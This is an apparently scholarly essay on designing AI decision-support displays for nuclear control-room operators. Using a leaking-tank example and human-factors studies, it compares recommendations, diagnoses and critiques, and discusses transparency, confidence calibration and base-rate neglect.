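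Researchers have studied this trade-off most directly with head-mounted displays, which superimpose information on the wearer's view. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays*, collected 82 effect sizes from 17 studies on whether to overlay information or show it separately, for instance on a tablet. They treat the benefits and drawbacks as dependent on the task. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025) later compared the drawbacks of the two arrangements. Separate displays require repeated scanning and head movements, which can become tiring, while an overlay causes problems when the wearer needs to see something faint behind it. These studies suggest that both arrangements have drawbacks, but a control-room panel isn't a headset, so the results can't be used to determine how far from the gauge advice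 should appear.

A workable compromise is to separate advice from measured data more by appearance than by distance. The wiki page bans both AI output among the instruments and instrument readings among the AI output. The first ban protects the operator who is reading a gauge, but the second makes the advice harder to check and protects nobody, as long as the readings come straight from the data system and carry their usual marks. NUREG-0700 normally limits repeated information, but it allows repeats that save the operator excessive movement.

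For the tank, the adviser could have a fixed, outlined area directly beside the tank display, with its own live copies of the three readings. Line B would be the same colour in both places so the operator could find it at once. A small outline could also mark line B on the plant diagram, provided the operator could switch it off and it never hid a reading. This layout extrapolates from research on other tasks, so a plant would need to try it with its own crews.

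### Why generated prose is harder to mark

An expert system's output usually comes in pieces that its programmers defined, so the display software can tell a reading from a conclusion. A language model produces running text. In the tank case, it might write:

> Make-up flow has climbed to 5.5 kg/s against an outflow of 4.0, so line B is losing about 1.5 kg/s and the make-up valve will reach its limit in about half an hour unless you close it.

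This sentence contains a reading, two calculations (the outflow is a sum over several meters), a diagnosis, a forecast and an instruction. If the designer outlines the whole sentence as advice, the measured 5.5 looks like an opinion, but without the outline the suspected leak looks like a measurement. The designer could colour each phrase separately, but something would have to classify each phrase, and if the language model does that, the colours are no more reliable than the text.

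Only the word "so" marks the step from data to diagnosis. A reader can easily miss it and fail to consider a drifted meter or an open sampling valve. The last word, "it", is a worse problem. It should mean line B, but a reader could take it to mean the make-up valve, which is the nearest valve in the sentence. Closing that valve would cut off the tank's water supply while the leak continued.

A gauge display copies its value from the data system by a fixed route, whereas a language model generates a number such as "5.5" in the same way as it generates the words around it. The number will usually match the data the model received, but it could be misquoted or come from earlier in the conversation, and an operator could not tell this by looking at it.

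### Fixed types and inserted numbers

*HSI Architecture* proposes "typed artefacts", which are predefined formats for everything an AI adviser sends to the operator, so that operators don't have to interpret free text under time pressure. The five types are parameter assessment, procedure recommendation, trend analysis, alarm interpretation and projection summary. These types classify whole messages by purpose, so a parameter assessment could still put a reading and a judgement in one sentence. To keep the two apart, the designer also needs to assign a type to each part of a message.

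The numbers can come from outside the model altogether. One way to build such a system for the tank is as follows:

1. The data system takes a snapshot of the plant. Each reading in it has an identifier, a value, a unit, a time and a quality mark.
2. Ordinary software does the arithmetic. It subtracts outflow from make-up flow, gives the result its own identifier and records which readings went into it.
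3. The language model receives the snapshot and fills in a form with a separate field for each type of content. Where a number belongs, it enters the identifier and no digits.
4. A checking program rejects the form if an identifier does not exist, if a compulsory field is empty or if the model has written a number into a text field.
5. The display software looks up each identifier, inserts the value from the snapshot and draws every field in the style for its type.

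The leak message would then look like this:

| Type | Content | Source | Quality or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Make-up flow 5.5 kg/s | Make-up meter, 14:32 | Unvalidated, no second measurement |
| Calculated | Total outflow 4.0 kg/s | Sum of outflow meters, 14:32 | All meters valid |
| Calculated | Unaccounted flow 1.5 kg/s | Make-up minus outflow | Unvalidated; meter tolerance explains at most 0.19 |
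| Predicted | Make-up valve fully open at 15:05 | Trend from 14:12 to 14:32 | If the flow keeps rising at this rate |
| Inferred | Probable leak in line B | Balance above, pressure drop in line B | Meter drift, a stuck level gauge and an open sampling valve not ruled out |
| Recommended | Close the line B valve at the tank | Leak procedure | Stops the pump that line B cools |

The table takes longer to read than the sentence, which matters in an emergency. A designer could put the last two rows at the top and hide the rest until the operator opens them. The short version still names the right valve and shows that the leak is an inference.

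This method prevents the model from inventing a reading, but the model can still misuse one. It might enter the identifier for line C's pressure in a diagnosis about line B, and the display would then insert an accurate but irrelevant number. The checking program can catch some of these errors if it knows which instruments belong to which line. Words such as "rising", "normal" and "high" are also claims about readings, so ordinary software should work them out from the trend and the plant's limits, just as it does the subtraction.

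If inserted values keep updating, the diagnosis "probable leak" may soon appear beside two flows that agree again, and the operator cannot see what prompted it. If the values are frozen instead, the operator may act on old numbers. The NRC's guidelines on fast-changing displays recommend showing a frozen copy together with the live display, with an obvious reminder that the copy is frozen. The adviser could therefore show "5.5 at 14:32, now 5.8", with the first figure marked as frozen.

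Fixed types also limit the form to what its designers expected. A model that detects something odd may put it in the nearest field, so that a vague suspicion appears as a diagnosis. Adding a field for other observations would help, provided that the display marks its contents as unclassified, but it will probably bring back some of the free text that the form was meant to remove.

### What a label can do

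An "AI Advisory" label is much easier to add than any of these measures, so designers may be tempted to rely on it alone. *HSI Architecture* cites no experiment showing that such labels change what operators do. They might make operators check more carefully. But if the label is on every message, operators may stop noticing it or trust everything under it a little less, including the good advice.

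To distinguish these effects, an experiment could measure how often operators open the source readings, and whether they do so more often when the advice is wrong. Counting rejections would not be enough, because an operator whom the label has made suspicious may reject advice at random, even though most of it is right.

The wording of the label probably matters too. With "Inferred from pressure in line B", the operator at least knows which gauge to check, whereas "AI-generated" only identifies the author of the message.

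## Should the system recommend an action or help the operator judge?

A designer has to decide what the advice should contain, as well as mark it clearly so that operators can tell it from measurements. Once the adviser in the tank example has detected the missing 1.5 kilograms per second, it could recommend which valve to close or help the operator work out what is wrong. The table shows five forms of support, with invented details.

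| Form of support | What the adviser shows | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Isolate line B" | Accept or refuse |
| Diagnosis | "Probable leak in line B" | Judge whether it is true and choose a response |
| Ranked candidates | Leak in line B 60%, drifted make-up meter 30%, stuck level gauge 10% | Choose between the causes, then choose a response |
| Evidence on the operator's hypothesis | The operator enters "make-up meter has drifted". For: the meter is overdue for calibration. Against: the make-up valve has opened further, and pressure in line B has dropped | Think of the hypothesis, weigh the evidence and choose a response |
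| Critique of the operator's plan | The operator enters "close the line B valve". The adviser warns that this will stop the pump that the line cools | Make the plan, then decide whether the objection matters |

The system can offer a recommendation, a diagnosis or a list of candidates before the operator has proposed anything. It can't offer evidence or critiques until the operator has a hypothesis or a plan, so these take longer and are little use to an operator who has no idea what is happening.

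The open sampling valve is not in the table because the adviser has no data on it. The list of candidates is the most misleading about this omission, because its percentages add up to 100 and leave no room for a cause the developers forgot. A line for "something else" would at least remind the operator that the list may be incomplete.

### Why recommend at all?

The main argument for recommending an action is speed. Thomas and colleagues built the Idaho prototype for upsets in which a crew may not have time to diagnose the fault and act. In one demonstration scenario, reactor coolant leaks outside the containment building, and the crew must shut down the reactor unless it can deal with the leak very quickly. The software shows a warning with a timer, identifies the leak and suggests actions. Its "Show Me" buttons open the plant diagram and the procedure.

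In the other scenario, a pump stops and the software cannot identify the cause, so it offers the alarm procedure and ways to start another pump. A recommendation can therefore be useful without a diagnosis, since the plant needs the flow back whatever stopped the pump.

A recommendation may also be better than what the operator would have found alone. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights that ran into bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots randomly assigned to each version.

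In the sketching version, the pilot drew a new route on a map, point by point, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and altitudes. The constraints version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

On one flight, from Oakland to Joliet, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and the pilot could pass it to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the constraints version. On a harder flight, one pilot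 with the sketching version chose a detour that burned 24% more fuel than a more reasonable route.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments on other tasks and found a similar benefit. As working automation took over more of the task, people generally performed better and had a lower workload, but those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions, which is roughly the boundary between a diagnosis and a recommendation.

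### When the recommendation is wrong

Layton and colleagues designed one flight so that the automatic suggestion would be poor. The aircraft was two minutes into a trip from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the thunderstorms ahead reached 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's 33,000-foot limit. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was better because summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the gap could have closed before the aircraft got there.

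| Version of the tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The four pilots with the automatic version do not seem to have accepted the suggestion blindly, since pilots in that group explored more than anyone else. Several of them planned the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes near the end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then fell back on the computer's suggestion without considering what would happen if the forecast for the eastern route was wrong. One of the four said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

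Another flight suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who drew their own route past a storm had to choose each leg, which made them zoom in on the turning point. There they could see how close the shorter route came to the storm, and six of the ten took a wider detour. In each of the other two groups, nine of the ten accepted the computer's shorter route, mostly after looking at the national map. Both routes were reasonable on this flight, but the pilots who drew their own were more likely to look at the data that would have revealed a bad one.

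The experiment is better evidence of how suggestions affect people than of how large the effect is. With ten pilots per group, a gap of one against four is weak evidence. By Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples, a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the versions made no difference. Having people do the work themselves also doesn't guarantee that they do it well. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had seen no suggestion, but he picked each leg separately and never compared the whole route with the western one.

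Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared information with instructions more directly. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it, and nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display, especially with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

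That conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule, because a recommendation that is occasionally wrong may still do more good than harm. Suppose that operators with a recommendation respond correctly 98% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. With a status display, they respond correctly 90% of the time when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. These figures are invented. If the adviser is right in a share *r* of cases, the recommendation produces more correct responses when:

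0.98*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*) > 0.90*r* + 0.70(1 − *r*)

This is true when *r* is above about 0.79, so an adviser that is right nine times in ten would meet this threshold. But software tends to fail in situations that its developers did not foresee, and some of these are dangerous. If a mistake does ten times as much harm in the cases where the adviser is wrong, the threshold rises to about 0.97.

### The operator as a filter

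In 1985 David Woods, then at the engineering company Westinghouse, raised an objection to recommendations that goes beyond error rates. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he described a typical expert system of the time, in which the user supplies the data, the machine produces a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user has little part in the reasoning but has to filter out the machine's bad answers, and Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people could do this.

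He also described a "double-bind" between responsibility and authority. The operator is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine. But if the only options are to accept or reject its advice, the operator may come to reject everything, or may never dare to overrule it because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. In the tank case, an operator who wrongly refuses to isolate line B will have to explain why they ignored the advice, while one who isolates it needlessly can say that the system recommended it.

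Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system directed the work, and the technicians carried out its tests and reported the results. It performed poorly in situations its designers had not anticipated, such as a mistaken reading or a misunderstood instruction. Technicians who formed their own view of the fault and steered the system did better than those who passively followed it. The study concerned one system that gave its users very little control, so it is better evidence against that arrangement than against recommendations in general.

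### Diagnoses and lists of candidates

An adviser can leave more of the reasoning to the operator by giving only a diagnosis. The operator then has to choose the response, and can use knowledge that the adviser lacks, such as whether the plant can spare the pump that line B cools. A single diagnosis can still narrow the operator's thinking. Woods noted that people troubleshooting a process tend to settle on one explanation too early, and asked whether a machine that offered its own answer would make this worse.

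A ranked list shows that there are other explanations, but the operator must still decide what to do with the numbers. Woods asked whether the machine's solution is the most likely entry or the one that would be most serious if true. He also warned that likelihood scores often establish only an order. A display that shows 60 for a leak and 30 for a drifted meter suggests that the leak is twice as likely, when the software's evidence may show only that it is more likely.

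Even accurate percentages do not settle what to do. Isolating line B has a definite cost, the loss of the pump, which can be called *P*. Leaving a real leak alone has a larger cost, *L*. If the probability of a leak is *p* and the operator has to choose now, isolation is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *P*

If the probability of a leak is 60%, isolation is justified only if a neglected leak is at least about 1.7 times as bad as losing the pump. At 30%, it has to be about 3.3 times as bad. A system that recommends isolation has a value for this ratio built in, even if its developers never thought about it. If the make-up valve will not reach its limit for another 33 minutes, the operator probably also has time to send someone to look at the line before deciding.

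The last flight in the 1994 experiment shows that experienced people can reasonably disagree about such trade-offs. A northern route used about 2% less fuel and was three minutes faster than a southern one, but it passed an isolated storm that was drifting slowly towards the route. A third of the 30 pilots chose the southern route. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right, and argued that people should be able to explore their own alternatives even when the computer makes suggestions.

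They also proposed that the computer show the best route of each type, such as one to the north and one to the south, so that the pilot must look at the data to choose between them. For the tank, the computer would show a leak and a drifted meter side by side, with the readings that distinguish them. Layton and colleagues did not test this idea, and they warned that people may fixate on the options shown and miss a better one that the computer left out.

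### Critiquing the operator's plan

Software that assesses the operator's own plan, as in the NRC's example of reversed roles, is called a critiquing system, or critic. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers critics suitable for open-ended work in which developers cannot give the software complete knowledge or users are unwilling to hand over the decision. A critic can be useful even if it can't solve the problem itself. For example, it can warn that closing line B will stop a pump if it has data on which equipment the line cools, without having to determine whether there is a leak.

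Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing expert system in blood-bank work, where medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react with donated blood. Across four cases, the group that used the system made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than the group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). Because the comparison was with no support, it does not show that a critique works better than a recommendation.

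*Critiquing* (1996), a thesis on emergency trauma care, argues that critiquing systems can be fast enough for emergencies, although the operator has to make a plan first. Its system, TraumaTIQ, evaluates the physician's plan as it develops and tries to intervene before a problem occurs, even when it has only part of the information. The program's evaluations significantly predicted human judges' overall ratings of the cases. This is evidence that the program picked up some of what experts care about, but it doesn't show that physicians treated patients better with it.

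A critic has to know what the operator intends. Typing out a plan would be an unwelcome extra task in a control room, but the critic could infer some of the plan from the procedure the operator opens or the valve they select. If the operator plans to close line B and no objection appears, the plan may be sound, or the critic may have no rule that applies to it. A short message listing what the critic checked would make the difference clear.

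### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed a similar change for modern machine-learning systems, called "evaluative AI". Designers often have a system make a recommendation and then explain it. Miller argued that adding an explanation still directs people's attention to the machine's answer and gives them little help with the alternatives. An evaluative system presents evidence for and against the hypotheses a person wants to consider, and need not recommend any.

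In the tank case, an operator who suspects the make-up meter would ask about it and learn that the make-up valve has opened further. A drifted meter would not cause this, because the controller responds to the level, not the flow. The operator could then ask about a leak in line B and compare the two answers. The approach suits problems like this, with a few plausible causes and half an hour to choose between them, but it would be a poor fit for a collision warning.

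It also cannot help if the operator never thinks of a possibility, such as the sampling valve, to ask about. If the adviser has no data on the valve, it should report that instead of returning an empty list of evidence, which could easily look like a reason to dismiss the idea.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared recommendations with "continuous support" in a study of 32 professional pilots, who had to decide where to divert an aircraft that could not continue as planned. Continuous support helped the pilots assess the situation and the available airports throughout the flight, so they could reason forward from the circumstances to a choice. A recommendation tends to make people work backwards, starting with the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it.

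Continuous support helped pilots think beyond what the system could take into account, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. However, their forward reasoning was easily disrupted. This is not a reason to remove recommendations altogether. Zhang reached a similar position in a doctoral thesis on AI decision support, which advises giving help in small pieces that people can use as needed and introducing any recommendation towards the end of the decision process. Whether operators should have to commit to a judgement before seeing the advice is a separate question.

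Language models make systems like this easier to build, because an operator can ask about a hypothesis in ordinary words, but they also bring new problems. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026), in *Criticality*, present a language-model tool meant to support critical thinking with evidence. Before building it, they studied how five professional decision-makers used language models at work. The participants spent a long time getting the model to understand their goals, and received very long answers with too little evidence and unstated assumptions. Five people are enough to identify such problems but not to show how common they are. For the tank, an adviser that answered every question with a page of arguments on both sides would be more balanced than one that recommended an action, but possibly less useful.

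### A diagnosis screen for reactors

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, combine several of these forms on one screen. Their system uses AI models to diagnose abnormal conditions and helps operators decide which abnormal operating procedure to enter. A button beside the diagnosis opens the corresponding procedure. The system leaves the choice of response to a separate module.

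The operator reads the screen from top to bottom and left to right:

1. A yellow panel shows the most likely condition and the number of its procedure. Selecting it opens a list of other candidates with confidence levels. If the operator picks one, the rest of the screen changes to match.
2. A colour-coded panel shows how long the crew has before the reactor trips, meaning that it shuts down automatically. The operator can open a list of the variables that could cause the trip and how close each one is to its limit.
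3. A diagram of the plant shows which systems contributed most to the diagnosis, in red, orange or yellow.
4. A verification panel shows whether each entry condition for the procedure is true or false. It also lists any instrument signals that have failed validation.
5. A shared detail panel shows the live values and trend graphs behind whatever the operator selects in the other panels.

Cho and Lee derived this order from two established models of how operators reason. One of them, the decision ladder, describes the steps between noticing an alert and choosing an action. They argue that a diagnostic aid should support these steps, such as comparing possible causes, as well as deliver a final result. They also advise caution about the AI itself, because diagnostic models may behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data, react badly to faulty instruments and perform worse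 in a real plant than in the simulator that produced the training data.

For the tank, the yellow panel would show a leak in line B and the time panel would show 33 minutes. An operator who doubted the leak could open the list of candidates, select "drifted make-up meter" and see the readings relevant to it. This is close to evaluative AI, except that the operator can only choose from the system's list.

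Two details of the design could weaken it. The alternative candidates stay hidden until the operator selects the diagnosis, so a hurried operator may see only one answer, in a bright panel with a button that leads straight to the procedure. Keeping the second candidate visible would take little space. The screen also shows signal validation only when there is a fault, which reduces clutter but could make an unvalidated signal, such as the make-up reading, look the same as a valid one.

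Cho and Lee describe the design and implementation of the interface but have not yet tested it with operators. They expect it to reduce mental workload and support faster, more accurate judgement. To test this, they plan to connect the module to a plant simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

*Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes how two licensed crews of three tried a version of Idaho National Laboratory's support system in a full-scale simulator. This version was built for the plant system that controls the volume and chemistry of reactor coolant, and the control board combined new digital displays with older analogue indicators and controls. The simulator could also reproduce the fully analogue board for comparison. The evaluation revealed stylistic problems and produced insights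 into operation and design for future control rooms. Two crews are enough to find a confusing screen but too few to establish whether operators handle a wrong recommendation better than a wrong diagnosis.

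## What must operators see to check the advice?

Operators need a way to check whether advice is right. Human-factors researchers usually discuss this as "transparency", a word with two nearly opposite meanings. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call them "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". Seeing-into transparency shows operators the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and effects. Seeing-through transparency makes the automation so unobtrusive that people feel they are working directly on the task. For instance, someone steering a robot remotely wants to feel present where the robot is, without thinking about the equipment in between.

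Both aims apply in some form to an adviser's screen, although the adviser can't be invisible because its advice has to appear somewhere. The operator of the leaking tank should be able to check the reasoning by finding the rule, inputs and steps behind "probable leak in line B". The operator should also be able to see the flows and the pressure in the line without the adviser's interpretation, so as to check the conclusion. If the make-up meter has drifted, faultless reasoning may lead to a wrong conclusion, and only other evidence from the plant, such as the position of the make-up valve, will reveal the mistake.

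Bye uses the same pair of terms differently. He uses "seeing-through transparency" to mean explaining the reasons for a conclusion, which he thinks an AI system might do even if its inner workings remain a black box. Specialists disagree about what these terms mean, so a specification that asks only for "transparency" is close to useless and should instead list what the screen must show.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of the seeing-through approach. Its flight-control software, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing considered the function fail-safe and left it out of the flight crew manual and the pilots' training. In two crashes that killed 346 people, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see or understand.

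Skraaning and his co-authors accept that some automation can be hidden. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. They also warn that showing operators everything would overload them. But hidden automation is tolerable only where people never have to step in, and an operator using an advisory system has to make a decision every time it gives advice.

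### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested seeing-into transparency with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The first two experiments studied automation of individual components, such as controllers, protections and short automatic programs. In the third, the automation carried out the plant's operating procedures. The outcomes below come from a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022). Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

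| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Automatic activity shown beside the components, dedicated displays, verbal messages | Two dedicated displays of the automation's current and past activities, planned actions and alerts |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of goals | Better | No difference |
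| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |

In the second experiment, operators reported better situation awareness when they received verbal messages about both what equipment had failed and why than when they received messages only about what had failed, or no messages. In the first experiment, where the feedback left out the reasons, transparency made no difference to their awareness. This suggests that an adviser should give causes as well as events, although the operators were rating their own awareness.

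The third experiment is the more useful warning. Crews detected fewer process deviations and verified less of the system's information when they had the extra displays than when they had to work out what was happening from the process readings alone. Van de Merwe and his co-authors suggest that the crews had trouble watching the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

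There are other possible explanations. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2009. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power, and the operators had never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. The third experiment differed from the other two in the kind of automation, how new it was to the operators and where the information was placed, and nobody can say which of these mattered most.

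An adviser controls nothing, so neither kind of automation is a close match. However, a panel full of the adviser's activities could compete with the plant displays for operators' attention in the same way. This is another reason to put advice beside the displays operators already watch, and to show anything unrelated to the advice only when they open it.

### Does transparency help people judge proposals?

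Van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that met their criteria, more than half of them military. Six of the 17 most closely match an advisory system, because people in them responded to proposals from the automation, such as a plan for defending a base with unmanned vehicles.

Three of these six studies found that people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones when the automation was more transparent. None found a drop in accuracy or a change in workload. One study found slower responses, two found faster ones and another found no difference in speed.

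In one study, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked diversions that a flight planner had suggested, and they did less checking when given more transparency. The display may have already given them the information they needed, or they may have just felt reassured. The number of checks doesn't show which explanation is right. We would also need to know whether the pilots still caught the bad suggestions.

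The evidence is encouraging but not strong. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, usually students or local residents. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and the reporting was too uneven for the reviewers to pool the results statistically. Measures of situation awareness can also disagree. In one study, a test of what people knew about the situation showed a benefit, but their ratings of their own awareness did not.

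Eight of the studies based their displays on a model called Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, which adds information in levels. For the tank, the first level would show that the adviser is looking for leaks and recommends isolating line B. The second would add its reasoning, such as the mass balance and the pressure drop, and the third would add predictions and their uncertainty, such as the time until the make-up valve is fully open. Skraaning and colleagues consider the model neither verified nor validated. The levels are a reasonable checklist, but different designers have put the same content at different levels, and the effects on performance do not reliably follow the predicted order.

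In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning.

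The dissertation that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also describes a practical way to choose what to show. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then developed the interface in workshops with five. For the tank, a designer could ask experienced operators how they would decide whether line B was leaking. If they would look at the pressure first, it should be the first thing on the screen.

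### Why a good explanation can mislead

Transparency can change how often people follow advice without making them better at spotting errors. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) studied an imperfect decision aid for avoiding ship collisions. In the first experiment, some participants received instructions before the task explaining which attributes the aid used. They followed the aid more often and performed better than those who did not, but they may simply have accepted more of its correct advice.

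In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the accuracy of the person and the AI together.

Suppose the tank's adviser explains its diagnosis of a leak with "make-up exceeds metered outflow by 1.5 kg/s, and the difference has grown for twenty minutes". The statement is true and may reassure an operator. But the adviser would give the same explanation if a sampling valve were open, or if it had trusted readings from a drifting meter. The explanation supports the diagnosis without giving the operator any way to find out if it is wrong.

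*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let decision-makers verify the answer. Many explanations describe how a system reached its conclusion, which may be of little use for verifying it. A short note that pressure is lower in line B than in the other lines, with a link to the gauges, might be more useful than a complete account of the adviser's rules.

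Simple arithmetic shows why the cost of verification matters. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *H* the harm it would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. The check is worthwhile when:

*q* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose the advice is wrong one time in ten, a check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error puts the pump cooled by line B out of service for an hour. Each check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or 4.8 minutes of pumping. If a minute of the operator's time is worth about the same as a minute of pumping, the check is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten.

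A useful explanation makes the check quicker by linking to the right gauge, or makes it more likely to reveal an error by pointing to evidence that would look different if the advice were wrong. A merely persuasive explanation does neither, but it lowers the operator's own estimate of *q*. If the operator comes to believe the advice is wrong only one time in fifty, the expected saving from checking seems to be just under a minute, so even the two-minute check looks like a waste of time.

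This argument has a limit, because operators can't easily check some advice. A forecast that a pump will fail next month may rest on patterns that no operator can confirm from a few readings. An explanation can still help an engineer investigate the forecast later, but an operator who must decide now needs a reliable record of how often such forecasts come true.

The wider evidence gives little support for adding explanations by default. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed this result.

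That seems to conflict with the three studies in which transparency helped people accept good proposals and reject bad ones. The tasks may explain some of the difference. In several of the studies of proposals, participants could check each plan against explicit criteria, such as search time and fuel consumption. The larger analysis covers many kinds of task and explanation, so its average is weak evidence about a display designed for one particular check. Still, the analysis puts the burden of proof on designers who claim that an explanation will help.

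### What a confidence figure means

When checking takes a lot of time or effort, operators have to choose which advice to check. A confidence figure could help them choose, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated system gives diagnoses with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. A system that gets only 30 out of 50 such diagnoses right (60%) is overconfident.

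A calibrated probability can still be useless for deciding which cases to act on. If 60 of 100 suspected leaks are real, an adviser that gives every case a 60% chance of being a leak is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the operator no way to distinguish one case from another. Suppose a second adviser gives 60 of the cases a 90% chance and the other 40 a 15% chance, and that 54 cases in the first group and six in the second are leaks. This adviser is also calibrated, and it separates the cases that need action from those that probably don't.

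The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a leak as 1 and no leak as 0, so lower is better. The first adviser scores 0.24 and the second 0.105. An evaluator should also check a table of stated confidence against actual results, because a poor score can come from either overconfidence or failure to tell cases apart.

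Real leaks are rare, which makes calibration hard to test. If an adviser gives ten diagnoses at 90% confidence and gets eight right, it may look overconfident. But a perfectly calibrated adviser would get eight or fewer right about 26% of the time. Developers can get more cases from a simulator, but faults usually occur far more often in a simulator than in a plant.

### When most leak reports are false

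Suppose that a leak detector assesses every unusual rise in make-up flow, and that a leak is the cause in 1 of 200 cases. The detector reports 95% of real leaks. It also reports a leak in 2% of the cases where there is none. In 20,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a leak | 95 | 398 | 493 |
| Detector reports no leak | 5 | 19,502 | 19,507 |
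| Total | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 493 leak reports are true, or about 19%. The detector works well, but there are so many more cases without a leak that a small fraction of them outnumbers nearly all the real leaks. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

chance of a leak, given a report = (0.005 × 0.95) ÷ (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.19

Operators who know only that the detector catches 95% of leaks may assume that a report is 95% likely to be true. This mistake, called base-rate neglect, comes from overlooking how common leaks are. Accuracy is no better as a description, because the detector is right in 98% of these cases, while software that never reported a leak would be right in 99.5%.

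The same arithmetic can make a confidence figure that looked good during development wrong in the plant. If half of the simulated histories used to train a detector contain leaks, a detector with these error rates would be right in about 98% of its leak reports on those histories. A screen could then display a "98%" that is well calibrated for the simulator. The true figure in the plant would still be 19%, because leaks cause only 1 in 200 cases there.

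A report with a 19% chance of being true may be very useful. The chance of a leak was 0.5% before the report, so the report has raised it almost fortyfold. The absence of a report is also informative, since only about 1 in 3,900 cases without a report has a leak. But isolating line B immediately would be justified only if neglecting a leak were at least 5.2 times as bad as losing the pump. In most cases it is better to make another check.

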